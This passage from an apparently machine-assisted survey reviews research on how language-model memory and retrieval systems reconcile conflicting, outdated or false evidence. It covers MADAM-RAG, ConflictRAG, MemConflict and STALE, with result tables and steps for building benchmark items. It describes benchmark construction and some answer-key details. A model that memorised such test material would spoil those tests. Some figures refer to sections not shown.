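Even when the software has detected that sources depend on each other, telling the model may not help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Llama 3.2 and phi4 went by the number of news reports, despite a note that the reports shared a source. A table of provenance worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but neither affected phi4. Removing the copies before the model read them protected Llama 3.2 against copied falsehoods, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had led it to accept those too.

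The software can instead keep all the reports and group them by origin. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) changed only the grouping of the records and found that this affected how much weight the model gave them. At Alder Street, the model would read one entry for the audit and one for the press, which would list both newspapers.

The labels should come from the system's own records. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the input authenticates the claim. A web page could gain influence just by calling itself an official audit.

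### Learning from known answers

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, May 2026) tested what a system can gain from labelled data, meaning past questions with known answers. A program invented 480 people and 30 days of events for each, then described those days through five sources: a long-term profile that could be stale, an optimistic planner, daily self-reports that were biased in different ways for different topics, and an activity log and a device log that both had gaps.

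The benchmark has 18 questions about each person, covering work, diet, social life, sleep and exercise. Repeating the whole process with four random seeds gives 34,560 instances. Each question has three or four possible answers, and fixed rules calculate the right one from the simulated data. A system can also skip a question.

For most of the methods, GPT-5.4 first extracted one answer from each source. The best method then applied Bayes' rule, using a table for each source and question that shows, for each possible true answer, how often the source gives each answer. This table holds more information than an accuracy score. For example, a planner that always lists one more workout than the user completes has an accuracy of zero, but software that has learned the pattern can recover the right number every time.

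| Method | Used labelled answers? | Accuracy when answering everything |
|---|---|---|
| Learned fusion of all five sources | Yes | 80.3% |
| Best single source for each question | Yes | 77.3% |
| Best prompted language model | No | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | No | About 69% |

The comparison between learned fusion and the prompted models is uneven because, in each run, the fusion method learned from the true answers of 216 people (3,888 labelled answers), while the models received only a prompt. The study attributes the gap partly to this design. Describing each source's bias in the prompt raised the models' accuracy by only 0.8 to 5.9 points. In one run, giving GPT-5.4 a few worked examples raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but it still trailed learned fusion.

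Choosing the best source for each question also required labels, and it came within three points of full fusion. Much of the benefit of labels in this benchmark therefore seems to come from learning which source to trust on which question. A builder with few labelled answers could start by learning to choose a source for each question.

To check whether GPT-5.4 was misreading the sources, the team gave it the same extracted answers as the fusion method. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% and fusion scored 80.3%. With answers read directly from the simulated data, which removes extraction errors, GPT-5.4 scored 73.5% and fusion 82.3%. Most of the gap arose when the methods combined the sources.

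Letting the systems skip questions widened the accuracy gap. The fusion method reached 85.3% accuracy while answering 78.3% of questions, and the best language model reached 71.0% while answering 95.4%. The fusion method produces a probability for each answer, so the team could set a skipping threshold on separate data. The language models output only a yes-or-no decision about skipping. However, by these figures, roughly three in five of the answers that the fusion method withheld would have been right.

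The main obstacle to using this method in practice is getting labels, because a real assistant seldom learns facts such as how many times its user actually exercised last month. The simulated biases are also more regular than real ones, since each source distorts a given topic in a consistent direction. However, when the team changed the strength of the biases and the amount of missing data, the fusion method lost an average of at most 1.6 points compared with a version retrained for each change.

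### One agent per document

All the methods so far produce one answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, which is designed to keep several valid answers while dropping false ones. Separate agents, all running on the same model, each answer the question from one retrieved document. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, summarises the answers and explains which ones it accepts. The agents read this summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

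Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor of the same name, and a false one gives 1998. The aggregator should keep 1963 and 1956, explain that they belong to different people, and reject 1998. Because each document has its own agent, the professor's single document is less likely to be overlooked when several others are about the player.

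To test this, the team built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with one to three valid answers each. Each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. A question can also come with up to two documents in which the team replaced a valid answer with a false one, and up to two that are irrelevant or low-quality. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one.

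The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval tests resistance to false documents, and AmbigDocs tests how systems handle questions with several valid answers.

| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

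The gains are large when false documents are the only problem, but small on RAMDocs, which combines the problems. For Llama, the gain on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 11.4 points on AmbigDocs, but that compares the method with a more elaborate one that did worse than the single prompt. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may score very differently.

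With five documents and three rounds, MADAM-RAG makes up to 18 model calls where ordinary RAG makes one, though it stops early if no agent changes its answer. The later rounds may not be worth the extra calls. Three rounds scored 5.3 points higher than one on FaithEval, but on RAMDocs the share of given answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% to 68.6%, and the share of valid answers found tended to fall slightly.

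MADAM-RAG's separate agents reduced the effect of repetition. When one document supported one valid answer and up to three supported another, the single prompt lost up to 8 points as the imbalance grew, while MADAM-RAG stayed fairly steady. Extra false documents hurt every method. With three, the single prompt lost 46 points, while MADAM-RAG also declined but remained ahead.

It is less clear what a debate can add when the documents give no reason to prefer one claim. A model may reject 1998 because it learned about Michael Jordan in training, but it has no such knowledge of Alder Street. An agent given a news article with the figure 60 can only repeat that figure. The agents also share a model, so they may all find the same error plausible. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns against counting such agents as independent. Builders who use this method for local facts should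 give the aggregator the date and source of each document.

### Detecting the conflict before answering

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate step that looks for contradictions before the model answers. Five retrieved documents form ten pairs, and having a language model check every pair is expensive. A small classifier checks them first and passes only the uncertain pairs to the language model. The classifier handled 73% of pairs by itself. Detection was 90.8% accurate and cost $0.026 per question, compared with 95.1% and $0.068 when the language model checked every pair.

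ConflictRAG then sorts each conflict into one of three types:

- For a factual conflict, a language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The software combines the scores and picks the best document.
- For a temporal conflict, the answer gives priority to the newest document and notes the change.
- For a conflict of opinion, the answer presents every view with its source.

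ConflictRAG thus assumes a single true answer for factual conflicts, a single current answer for temporal ones, and no single answer for opinions. It has no conflict type for factual disputes that the evidence can't settle, and TANGLE tests such disputes directly. If the city and the operator counted different numbers of beds on the same day, ConflictRAG would probably pick one of the two counts.

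The method for combining scores gives the most weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most, whether or not those criteria predict which document is right. It still chose the right source in 82.7% of 200 human-checked cases, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly.

ConflictRAG scored 65.8% to 71.4% on three benchmarks with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. The best alternative was a single structured prompt that told the same model to find the conflicts, classify them and resolve them. ConflictRAG beat it by 5.3 to 6.1 points, or 3.1 to 3.7 after correcting for the judge's possible preference for ConflictRAG's format. The prompt alone beat ordinary RAG by 12 to 14 points, so a builder should try such a prompt first and then measure whether the full pipeline adds enough to justify its cost.

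In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train the model itself to weigh and reconcile sources. The model first writes a structured trace in which it judges whether each document supports an answer and names one of the five kinds of conflict defined by Cattan and colleagues. It then answers with citations or refuses. Like ConflictRAG, this method doesn't treat conflicting opinions as having a single correct answer.

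The team trained four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others. The models improved most at deciding when to refuse, which the team measured with an F1 score. This score is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. It was at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards under all three prompts. Models trained on the same examples without the trace did worse on every measure under the shortest prompt.

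The trace didn't consistently help the models find the right answer. The share of responses that adopted the correct answer rose in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The trained models also write about ten times as much text as models trained to give only the answer, which makes each question slower and more expensive to answer. The questions that call for a refusal are ones whose documents don't support any answer, so the results give little evidence about whether these models would decline to choose when two well-supported claims contradict each other.

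## Building test material that a simple rule cannot pass

A test of reconciliation is useful only if a system that never reconciles anything does badly on it. The latest-write rule is a good check because it always keeps the most recently written claim, which takes no judgement. The rule does about as well as anything can on one well-known conflict test, and a new test that copies that format will have the same weakness.

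### How three benchmarks pose a conflict

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some test knowledge updates, in which the user gives a personal detail in an early session and a new value for it later. The right answer has to reflect the change. Thirty questions call for abstention because they ask about things the user never mentioned. None of the question types covers a later statement that is false, or two statements that the evidence can't decide between.

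In an August 2024 pilot, Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as a chat went on. Knowledge-update questions are poorly suited to catching this, because a system that has replaced the old value with the new one still has all the information it needs to answer them.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench. Its conflict task uses a numbered list of short facts, up to 262,000 tokens long. The list includes pairs of statements from MQuAKE, an older dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. Each pair has a true fact and a rewritten version that contradicts it, and the rewritten version is supposed to come later in the list. In the prompt, the system is told that newer facts have higher numbers and that it should go by the newest. Single-hop questions require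 one fact, and multi-hop questions require combining several, such as to find where a person's spouse died.

Under this rule, the answer scored as correct can be false in the real world. *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on a memory system, describes a case in which the model gave the true answer, *Rurouni Kenshin*, but was marked wrong because the newest entry listed *The Fairly OddParents*.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAM, a benchmark that defines the right answer differently. It has 100 machine-written conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each with two questions about contradictions. A language model adds the contradictions to each conversation's plan before other models write the dialogue. In one example, the user says they have never attended a property webinar or investor meetup, but also mentions attending a webinar on rental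 homes in Turkey. When the user asks whether they have ever attended one, the ideal answer points out the contradiction and asks which statement is correct.

The marking scheme for these questions has four parts: noting the contradiction, mentioning one claim, mentioning the other, and asking for clarification. A system that follows the latest-write rule mentions only one claim, so it can earn at most a quarter of the marks. Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 with the full history, with retrieval, and with their own memory design. No combination averaged above 0.06 out of 1 on contradictions, while the best score on updates was 0.45.

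A weakness of BEAM's contradiction questions is that they all call for the same kind of response. A system that answered every question with "You've contradicted yourself, which is right?" would get half the marks on them without finding either claim, though it would fail most of BEAM's other questions. The webinar example may also be an ordinary update rather than a contradiction. Unless the dates rule this out, the person could have attended their first webinar after saying they had never attended one.

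### A test that the latest-write rule passes

Volkov and colleagues reran part of MemoryAgentBench's conflict task to test StateFuse, their store that keeps conflicting facts. They extracted the 282 questions that involved conflicting facts and compared several stores, using the bold and cautious resolvers described earlier. The withheld column below can be calculated from the other figures.

| Store | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Conflicts shown |
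|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateFuse or a plain list of current values, bold | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Raw log, bold | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Latest-write | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| StateFuse or a plain list of current values, cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 33.0% | 100% |
| Raw log, cautious | 64.9% | 2.1% | 33.0% | 0% |

Every store that always answered scored 97.5%, including the one that had discarded the old values. Volkov and colleagues attribute the tie to the answer key, which usually treats the latest fact as correct. A product that silently overwrites old claims would therefore score as well as one that keeps both claims with their sources, so a buyer could not tell them apart by their scores.

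This test cannot reward caution, because its 282 questions include none for which declining is the right response and no corrections that a system could recover from. The cautious resolver therefore looks terrible on it. By the figures above, it withheld 93 answers, about 92 of which would have been right.

The last column does distinguish between the stores, but it isn't part of the benchmark's score. It also mostly reflects whether a store was designed to list conflicting values, since stores that do will show every such conflict and the others will show none.

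Real memory systems do much worse on the same task. On the longest list, Hu and colleagues reported single-hop and multi-hop scores of 18% and 2% for Mem0, 7% and 3% for Zep, and 78% and 28% for GPT-5-mini, which read the list directly and did best. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) presents a small program with no language model that scored 88% and 36% on that list. It matches each statement against 35 sentence patterns, keeps the newest value of each attribute and looks up the answer. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in extracting, finding and chaining facts in a very long list rather than in deciding between claims, so the low scores don't show that these systems can't handle contradictions.

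The program, which kept the newest value, answered 642 of the 800 questions correctly (80.25%). The StateFuse rerun scored higher, at 97.5%, partly because the program failed to parse some statements and sometimes followed the wrong chain of facts. A version that kept the oldest value got 526 of those 642 questions wrong, so the order of the facts decides most answers.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also read the 158 questions that their program got wrong, and found that 67 of them had an expected answer that couldn't be derived from the newest facts. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. One multi-hop question ultimately asks for India's capital, and the answer key has New Delhi, so a system that follows the prompt and answers Grosseto is marked wrong.

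Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84.7% of the questions that the program solved and 10.4% of these 67. Some of that gap reflects difficulty, since most of the 67 are multi-hop questions and half come from the longest list. On multi-hop questions about the longest list, Gemini got only 4 of 36 right among those the program solved and 1 of 34 among the 67. Even so, the 67 questions account for 30% of its errors, which the overall score of 75% does not show.

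A loose pass criterion can hide unresolved conflicts. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* counted a question as passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in the ten retrieved results. Six systems scored 100% on single-hop questions from the two shorter lists. Under this criterion, a store that appends everything can pass even if it returns the old value beside the new one.

### What the mix of items decides

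A rule's score on a test is the share of items it happens to get right, so the test's designer sets that score by choosing the mix of items. Suppose a test has 100 items of up to three kinds: updates, false corrections of a stable fact, and conflicts that the evidence can't settle.

| Rule | 95 updates, 5 false corrections | 50 updates, 25 false corrections, 25 open conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Take the newest claim | 95% | 50% |
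| Take the oldest claim | 5% | 25% |
| Always report a conflict and decline to choose | 0% | 25% |

A system that reconciles sources and gets 90% of each kind right would score 90% on both mixes. That would put it five points behind the latest-write rule on the lopsided mix and 40 points ahead on the balanced one.

The lopsided mix may well be closer to real use, if most changes that users report are true. The 95% is then a fair estimate of how often the rule will be right in practice, but it gives no information about the other 5%, which may include the most serious errors. It is better to test each kind separately, with enough items for a stable score, and then weight the scores by how often each kind occurs in real use. With 25 items of one kind and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone moves the score by about 10 points in a typical run.

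Control items, whose sources don't conflict, should be scored separately for the same reason. Any rule that picks a value passes them, so adding 100 to the balanced mix would raise the latest-write rule's score from 50% to 75%.

A builder can also use simple rules to select the items. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* for StateMemBench, a benchmark of 234 long conversations. They wrote small programs called lazy readers. One returns the most recently mentioned value, one returns the most frequent value, and another repeats a stated total without recalculating it after one of its parts has changed. A scenario counts as a trap only if at least one lazy reader gets it wrong.

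If a benchmark included only items that defeat the newest-claim rule, a system that never updated anything might pass. StateMemBench therefore includes what Fan and colleagues call anti-trap scenarios, in which the earlier answer still holds and only a system that updates too readily would drop it.

### Nine steps for building the items

1. **Choose the attributes.** Wu and colleagues started from a list of 164 user attributes in categories such as lifestyle, belongings and life events. Each attribute should appear in several kinds of conflict. If every question about an address is an update and every question about a birthplace is a false correction, a system can pass by recognising the attribute.

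2. **Write the conflicting pair, or find one.** Each item should contain only one conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* took an example that mixed two disagreements, over which server address to use and how detailed a report should be, and made it into two cases. It also gives both sources equal prominence, so that layout doesn't decide the result. Some claims should be indirect. In LongMemEval, a simulated user might reveal a new car only by asking for help with car insurance.

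3. **Fix the right answer, or record that there is none.** This should happen before anyone writes the text. Fan and colleagues first write each scenario as a list of events, such as a value changing or a retraction, and a program replays the events to compute the answer. A language model then turns the events into dialogue. They also record the answer that a system would give if it had missed the change. For Alder Street's new floor, the key would list 60 as right, 40 as outdated and 50 as a blend. For an open conflict, it would list both claims and what could settle the matter.

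4. **Set the dates and provenance.** Every claim needs a date and a place in the order of arrival, and in some items the two should disagree, as when the caseworker uploads the March directory in December. Otherwise a system that looks only at arrival order will pass. The sources must also contain whatever a careful reader would need, such as the newspaper's printed correction. In an open conflict, nothing in the dates or the sources' authority should favour either side.

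5. **Place the claims at a chosen distance.** They can share a page or sit months of conversation apart. Length matters a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' validation runs, the reasoning model o4-mini got 80% of multi-hop questions right with a list of 6,000 tokens and 14% with one of 32,000. A short version of each item shows whether a system that fails the long one can handle the conflict at all.

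6. **Add similar but irrelevant claims.** In TANGLE, the benchmark of open conflicts, Yang and colleagues include memories on the same topic that don't help to settle the question. For Alder Street, that could be a note about the 60 beds at a different shelter on Alder Avenue. The closer these claims come to the real ones, the likelier they are to create a second conflict by accident, so software should check that none of them gives a value for the attribute in question. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating filler chats from attributes that didn't conflict with the evidence, which is safer but makes the test easier.

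7. **Add control items.** The simplest way is to copy an item and either remove the second claim or make it agree with the first. The two versions then differ only in the conflict. MemoryAgentBench's lists contain natural controls as well, since Qin and Lu found that 37% to 45% of the attributes in three of them never change.

8. **Have people check the result.** Software can do the first pass. Fan and colleagues used it to confirm that every necessary fact appeared in the intended session, and regenerated any dialogue that failed. People are still needed for ambiguous questions, and some get past them. Two of BEAM's published examples ask about a user's initial capital for property investment. The answer is $50,000 when the question is how much the user "had set aside" and $60,000 when it is how much they have allocated. If both concern the same user, as they appear to, a system that gives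 the current figure twice will lose marks on one of them. Checkers should answer each question from the sources before they see the key.

9. **Run trivial baselines.** These should include the newest claim, the oldest, the most frequent, a response that always reports a conflict, and a model that gets the question with no sources. If any of them comes close to the best real system, the mix needs to change. The builder should fix the rules before looking at the results, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did by developing their program on the shortest list and then running it unchanged on the other three. The items that a rule fails deserve reading too, because some may have the wrong answer in the key.

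### Planted and natural contradictions

The three benchmarks above all use planted conflicts. The alternative is to search real documents for unintended contradictions, as Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) did across English Wikipedia in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They built CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to find evidence against a given fact and show it to a person, who decides whether the two conflict.

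One example is an error that few test writers would think of planting. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, possibly because an editor copied his year of birth.

Natural contradictions are more realistic, but a builder can't choose what they are about. In WikiCollide, the benchmark Semnani and colleagues made from their findings, 54.7% of the inconsistencies are numerical, and 42% of those differ by one, often in a date. Pairs that differ by one can't be used to detect blending, because there is no whole number between, for example, 1515 and 1516. Encyclopedia articles also lack much of what a personal memory contains, such as users changing their minds or misspeaking.

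Whoever builds a planted item knows the answer because they chose it, provided the rest of the material doesn't interfere. With natural material, people have to establish the label. A positive label in WikiCollide is solid because annotators could point to the contradicting passage. A "consistent" label is weaker because annotators checked an average of 21 passages for each such fact and couldn't rule out a contradiction elsewhere in the encyclopedia.

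Semnani and colleagues checked two datasets built on the assumption that Wikipedia is consistent. They found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA and 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS contradicted something else in Wikipedia. A benchmark builder who takes "no conflict" control items from such a dataset will penalise some systems for correctly warning of a contradiction.

Natural labels also go out of date. WikiContradict relied on tags that Wikipedia's editors had placed on contradictory passages, and many of those conflicts have since been resolved. WikiCollide uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2024, so its labels stay valid for that copy.

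Measuring how common contradictions are requires a random sample of natural material. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random. CLAIRE flagged 44 as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of them, which gives the 3.3% mentioned earlier. The true share is probably higher, because CLAIRE misses some. The share in WikiCollide is 34.7% of 955 facts because the team first filtered for likely conflicts to reduce the amount of annotation.

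This difference greatly affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of contradictions and raises a false alarm on 5% of consistent facts. About nine in ten of its alarms would be correct with WikiCollide's proportions, but fewer than four in ten would be correct if 3.3% of facts were inconsistent.

The last consideration is leakage, which occurs when test material appears in a model's training data. Wikipedia is standard training text, and most current models are newer than the 2024 copy, so they have probably been trained on both sides of many WikiCollide conflicts. A model may then answer from its training without weighing the passages. Invented subjects prevent this at first, but a published test can also end up in training data. A test built from event lists is easy to renew, because the builder can draw new values and generate new dialogue. MemoryAgentBench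 has a different problem, because it attaches false values to real subjects. A model that has learned India's capital must disregard it to score, so the result partly measures how readily the model does that.

Most builders should use planted items for the scored test, because only planted items let them control the mix and the answers. A few dozen natural conflicts from the system's own logs or documents are useful for checking whether the planted items resemble what users actually bring. A random sample of the logs shows how often each kind of conflict occurs, so that builders can weight the scores to match.

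## Testing whether a system can tell outdated, false and conditional memories apart

Two benchmarks from May 2026 plant conflicts in simulated chats. Each question has one right answer, which the latest-write rule can't reliably produce. MemConflict, by Tao and colleagues, puts three kinds of conflict from the earlier decision table into one chat history. In STALE, a user's circumstances change, but the user never says that the old fact is no longer true.

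### Three kinds of conflict in one history

In MemConflict, a dynamic conflict is a true update, such as the user moving to another city. A static conflict is a false correction of a fact that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. In a conditional conflict, two values hold under different conditions, such as a preference for coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

Tao and colleagues simulated 12 users. A language model wrote a profile for each user, with changeable states (such as residence, job and health), fixed facts, conditional preferences, and details about friends and relatives. The software then laid out a timeline from January 2022 to December 2025 and changed one or two states in each update session. Its rules prevented implausible sequences, such as a user immediately reversing a change for no reason. A model turned the timeline into dialogue, and people checked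 that every planned fact appeared and belonged to the right person.

Each user has an average of 52 sessions, about 204,000 tokens of chat and 124 questions, of which 91 concern dynamic conflicts, 17 static and 17 conditional. Each history also contains about 33 distracting facts about other people, such as a sister's birthplace, which might come up between two statements about the user's own birthplace. The system gets each question immediately after the session that completes the conflict, so it answers from the history up to that point.

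The benchmark scores both the answer and the notes behind it. Over *N* questions of one kind, the main measures are:

- answer accuracy = (questions answered correctly) / *N*
- support hit rate = (questions for which the top *K* retrieved notes include the one that supports the right answer) / *N*
- rank score = (1 / *N*) × Σ 1 / log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is the position of the supporting note, and a question adds 0 if the system didn't retrieve that note
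- conflict recognition = (static conflicts for which the system correctly reports that the history contains incompatible values) / *N*

The main experiment used *K* = 3. A supporting note gets a rank score of 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third.

The table shows the results for six memory systems as percentages. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average across the three kinds of question, so the large number of dynamic questions doesn't dominate it. Every system that needed a language model used a small GPT-5 model.

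| System | Dynamic accuracy | Static accuracy | Conditional accuracy | Overall accuracy | Conflict recognition | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 | 55.4 | 23.6 | 67.1 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 62.0 |
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 | 44.5 | 25.0 | 56.4 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 | 36.1 | 15.3 | 43.8 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 | 35.5 | 6.9 | 47.4 |
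| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 28.2 | 20.8 | 43.5 |

MemOS ranked first, but one of the paper's authors works at MemTensor, which develops MemOS. LangMem seems closest to following the latest-write rule, because it did best on true updates and poorly on everything else.

These scores are low even compared with a simple rule. A program that extracted every statement perfectly and always kept the newest would get all the dynamic questions right and all the static ones wrong. It would get half the conditional questions right if they were evenly split between an older and a newer preference. Its overall accuracy, which weights the three categories equally, would then be about 50%, close to that of MemOS. Weighting every question equally instead would raise its score to about 80%, because nearly three-quarters of the questions are dynamic.

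Because static conflicts involve only fixed attributes and dynamic conflicts only changeable ones, a slightly cleverer program could pass almost everything without weighing any evidence. It would keep the newest residence, the oldest birthplace and every conditional preference. The published construction steps also don't require the dialogue to contain any clue that the later birthplace is false. Real users sometimes get a fact wrong first and correct it later, and a system that always kept the first birthplace would get those cases wrong. Anyone who reuses this design should add cases where a user correctly revises a fixed fact, with enough evidence in the dialogue to recognise the correction.

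The conditional questions may be easier than the requests a real assistant gets. A question like "When does the user prefer coffee?" already contains the preference, so the word "coffee" identifies which of the two conflicting notes to use. A real user might just ask for a drink at eight in the morning, and the system would have to notice the time and connect it to the right note.

Since simple rules would do so well, most of the difficulty must lie in extracting and finding the statements. Tao and colleagues found that for most wrong answers, the supporting note wasn't among the three retrieved. Every system did worse when the history was longer, and when the conflicting statements were 20 to 25 sessions apart instead of 5 to 10. Removing the facts about other people helped every system, but some still did better than others.

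### Right answers without recognition

Memobase gave the true value for 41.7% of static conflicts but recognised only 6.9% of them as conflicts. If both figures cover the same questions, it answered at least 34.8% correctly without recognising the contradiction in the history.

A system could give such an answer because it never extracted the false statement, because it discarded the statement without keeping a record, or because it stored both statements and happened to retrieve only the true one. The answer is the same in each case, but a system that missed a false statement by luck could also miss a true correction.

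Suppose a client's file at a housing charity gives her year of birth as 1984, and a later note gives 1948. An assistant that answers "1984" may well be right. But if it hasn't recognised the conflict, it can't tell the caseworker about the later note, so nobody will check the client's documents. If 1984 is the typing error, the wrong year stays in use.

Recognising a contradiction doesn't guarantee a right answer either. LangMem recognised 20.8% of static conflicts but answered 19.4% correctly, so it must sometimes have noticed a contradiction and still chosen the false value or given no usable answer. The best system, A-Mem, recognised only a quarter of the contradictions.

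The recognition measure counts only real conflicts, so a system that reported a contradiction every time would score 100%. Anyone using this measure should also ask the same question about control items without conflicts and report the false alarms alongside the score.

### Changes that nobody announces

Users in MemConflict state their updates openly, whereas *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies "implicit conflict", in which nobody announces the change. A scenario qualifies only if no later message negates the old belief, corrects it or describes it as out of date, but ordinary knowledge shows that the belief no longer holds.

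The benchmark has two types of implicit conflict. In Type I, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In Type II, the new statement concerns a different attribute, but its consequences undermine the old belief. A user might say he cycles to work every day, then months later say he has broken his leg. He never mentions the bicycle again, but the assistant should stop planning his commute around it.

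At Alder Street, a Type I conflict could arise if the file lists 40 beds and the manager later writes that she needs sheets for all 60. A Type II conflict could arise if a fire inspector closes the top floor. The latest-write rule would then keep the old bed count, because there is no newer one.

Chao and colleagues built 200 scenarios of each type. Language models wrote the pairs of statements and the questions, and members of the research team reviewed them. Each pair appears in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. The team screened the filler chats in that history for anything that might affect the old fact. Some new circumstances, such as a broken leg, are temporary, so the team also checked that each question came while they still applied.

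Each scenario has three questions. In one version of the cycling example, the user loves his daily 10-mile ride to the office and later complains that a doctor wants him to keep his leg cast on for at least six more weeks.

- A direct question asks whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A question with a false premise says that the user enjoys his bike commute and asks for a new scenic route for tomorrow.
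- An ordinary request mentions neither the bike nor the leg. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there.

A response to the direct question passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. A response to the false premise must notice it or take account of the new circumstances. A response to the ordinary request must recommend something that suits those circumstances, and vague advice fails. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the responses and agreed with human labels 95.8% of the time.

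The table shows the percentage of responses that passed. The first four rows show models that read the history directly. The other rows show memory systems running on GPT-4o mini, including CUPMEM, a prototype that Chao and colleagues built.

| System | Overall | Direct: Type I | Direct: Type II | False premise: Type I | False premise: Type II | Ordinary request: Type I | Ordinary request: Type II |
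|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| Zep | 6.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
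| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the plain models, at 55.2%. On Type I conflicts, it recognised 92% of the changes when asked directly, but only 30% of its responses passed when the question presupposed the old fact. The history was the same in both cases, so the model could usually tell that the fact had changed but often went along with a user who assumed it hadn't. A test that asks only direct questions would miss this failure.

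Type II conflicts were harder than Type I for almost every system and question. The right answer to some of them is also debatable. In one published example, the user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. According to the answer key, the user no longer lives in Portland, but they might be on holiday. The direct question allows for this, because a response passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold. Given an ordinary request, a sensible assistant might ask where the user is, but a strict judge could mark that response as too vague.

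Chao and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the attention patterns of two Qwen 3.5 models. There was clear attention from the question to both the old and new sessions, but much weaker attention from the new session to the old one. This is consistent with a model that doesn't revise the earlier information about the bicycle when it reads about the injury, and weighs the two only when a question arrives. However, attention patterns are only indirect evidence of what a model computes.

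### When the update is found but has no effect

LightMem scored highest among the existing memory systems, so Chao and colleagues examined its errors. For each question, they checked whether the new evidence was among the top 20 retrieved notes.

| Question | New evidence retrieved | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answers when new evidence was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
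| False premise | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Ordinary request | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

The search usually found the update, so retrieval alone can't explain the low scores. The old note usually ranked first for the direct and false-premise questions, which is unsurprising because both mention the old fact. It ranked first far less often for ordinary requests, which don't mention the old fact. But even when LightMem had retrieved the new evidence for an ordinary request, it answered wrongly 78.6% of the time.

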